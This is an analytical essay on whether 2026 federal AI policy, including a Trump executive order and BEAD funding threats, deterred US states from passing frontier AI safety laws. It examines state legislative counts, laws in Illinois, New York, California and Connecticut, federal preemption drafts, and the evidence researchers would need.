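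Frontier bills are harder to count than frontier laws. *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* lists at least 12 bills in nine states in the category that includes Utah's HB 286 and Michigan's HB 4668. These bills vary widely in strength, and some have been pending since 2025. Of those nine states, only Illinois enacted a new frontier safety law in 2026.

#### Fewer states, narrower laws

Brennen's count gives critics some support. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. But the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet only in odd-numbered years, as MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains, which could account for up to four of the ten-state drop. Ten other states without a new AI law were still in session. National Law Review reports that legislative activity on AI sped up from May through August,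 which also suggests that any early deterrent effect was temporary.

If the order deterred states, Republican-led states and those with more broadband (BEAD) money at stake should have been the least likely to pass AI laws. Brennen found no such simple pattern. By July, about 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. States with new AI laws had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, compared with $921 million for states without them. Critics would predict that gap, but it reverses once California is counted among the states with laws. BEAD totals are also a poor measure of what a state could lose, because the order threatens only the leftover money.

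These comparisons are weaker than a difference-in-differences study because they lack matching figures for 2025. They also cover all AI laws, so they do not show whether officials deterred frontier safety bills while tolerating laws on deepfakes.

Brennen sees a stronger case that the order affected the subjects of state laws. Trump's order had signaled that child safety and data centers were relatively safe subjects. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, eight of them in Republican-controlled states, and became more active on data centers. Broad protections against discrimination by algorithms nearly disappeared, and no state had passed a bill on liability for harm caused by AI tools by the middle of the year, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

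However, the move toward narrower laws began before the order. Future of Privacy Forum reported in October 2025 that lawmakers were moving away from broad laws like Colorado's toward disclosure rules for particular uses. Chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves would also have attracted attention without any signal from Trump. The order may have strengthened the trend, but the available counts can't separate its effect from what was already happening.

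### States that legislated after the order

Illinois is the best evidence against the claim that the order weakened state frontier safety laws. Its legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously, with Republican votes, and added the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The bill's sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the order's threats and called her state "pretty independent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). Federal pressure didn't prevent this law, and it is hard to argue that the law would have been much stronger without the order.

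New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Connecticut's whistleblower protection followed in 2026. According to Tam's *United States*, Connecticut also addressed how developers handle internal reports of risk. These laws show that the order's deterrent effect had limits. But all three states are run by Democrats, so their laws are weak evidence about states where legislators depend more on the president's goodwill.

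States also kept passing demanding laws on chatbots. In September, California required independent child safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). In October, New York banned a dozen kinds of unsafe chatbot features for minors, and its attorney general can ask for a chatbot to be shut down. These laws are stricter than a requirement to publish a framework. But they are weaker evidence that the order didn't deter states, because child safety was one of its exceptions.

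California may soon provide a better test. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, state officials proposed further AI safety legislation to close a federal oversight "gap". The proposal includes security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers for the state. If legislators enact most of it, the order will have done little to stop the most important state from going further. If they drop the strongest parts, researchers will have to find out whether they did so because of federal pressure, industry pressure or the cost.

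### Federal drafts that copied state duties

The Great American AI Act draft copies much of its text from the state duties it would replace. This also counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that the federal policy is meant only to remove those duties.

The draft did not copy all of the state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it left out the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require from large developers. It also left out the California and Illinois rules that companies must notify employees of their whistleblower rights and give them an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Trahan's office named two California laws on other subjects that the draft would preempt without copying them into its safety rules: AB 2013, on disclosing training data,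 and parts of SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content.

Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed independent organizations to verify AI developers' safety work, but the enacted version only directs a commission to study the idea. In June the House draft proposed a similar national licensing system. A provision dropped from a state bill can therefore return in a federal one, and it would protect more people if Congress enacted it.

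State provisions copied into a federal bill protect nobody until the bill becomes law, so a fair test would check whether each state duty became stronger or weaker in the final federal statute and note when the federal version took effect. Counting state laws would also understate the harm of discouraging states from passing them. Congress could borrow from SB 53 because California had enacted it. If federal officials deter states from trying new safety duties, Congress will have fewer tested ideas to borrow.

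### Findings that would confirm or refute the argument

The following findings would support the claim that federal policy weakens state protections.

- Frontier safety bills lose more duties after federal officials contact their sponsors than similar bills lose without such contact.
- More exposed states keep falling behind less exposed ones in 2027 and 2028, even after researchers account for party control.
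- State records show attorneys general dropping or delaying cases because of federal lawsuits or grant conditions.
- Developers remove specific promises from their frameworks soon after a state duty ends, while keeping the promises that European rules still require.
- Congress preempts state duties, and the federal replacements start late, demand less or go unenforced.

Other findings would count against it.

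- Republican-led states begin passing frontier safety laws while the order and the broadband threat remain in place.
- Vote counts and legislators' messages show that the failed bills lacked support before the White House intervened.
- After a state duty ends, developers keep testing as thoroughly and reporting as quickly, even when doing so delays a profitable release.
- A federal law takes effect without a gap, contains duties at least as strong, and leads to real penalties.

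### Records now missing

To properly measure exposure to federal pressure, researchers need a record of which legislators the White House contacted, when, and about which bills. News reports cover only the contacts that someone chose to disclose, so they probably miss bills that sponsors quietly abandoned or never introduced. State public records requests could fill part of this gap. The Commerce Department's unpublished list of state laws it considers onerous would also help, because it would identify the states at greatest risk of losing federal money.

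There is also no agreed list of frontier safety bills that records which duties each version contained. Without one, a bill like Tennessee's can be counted in a national total of AI laws even after its sponsor removes every duty on frontier developers. News reports can also be wrong about basic facts. Bloomberg Government reported in March that Utah's session had ended without passing any of several AI bills under debate, yet the governor signed HB 276 later that month.

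There are even fewer records of enforcement and developers' conduct. California's first public summaries, due in 2027, will cover incidents and whistleblower reports, so they need not include how many investigations the state opened or why it closed them. To study testing before release, researchers would need to know when a developer finished training a model, which tests it then ran, and whether any result delayed the release. They would need several years of this information from before any federal override, but SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months.
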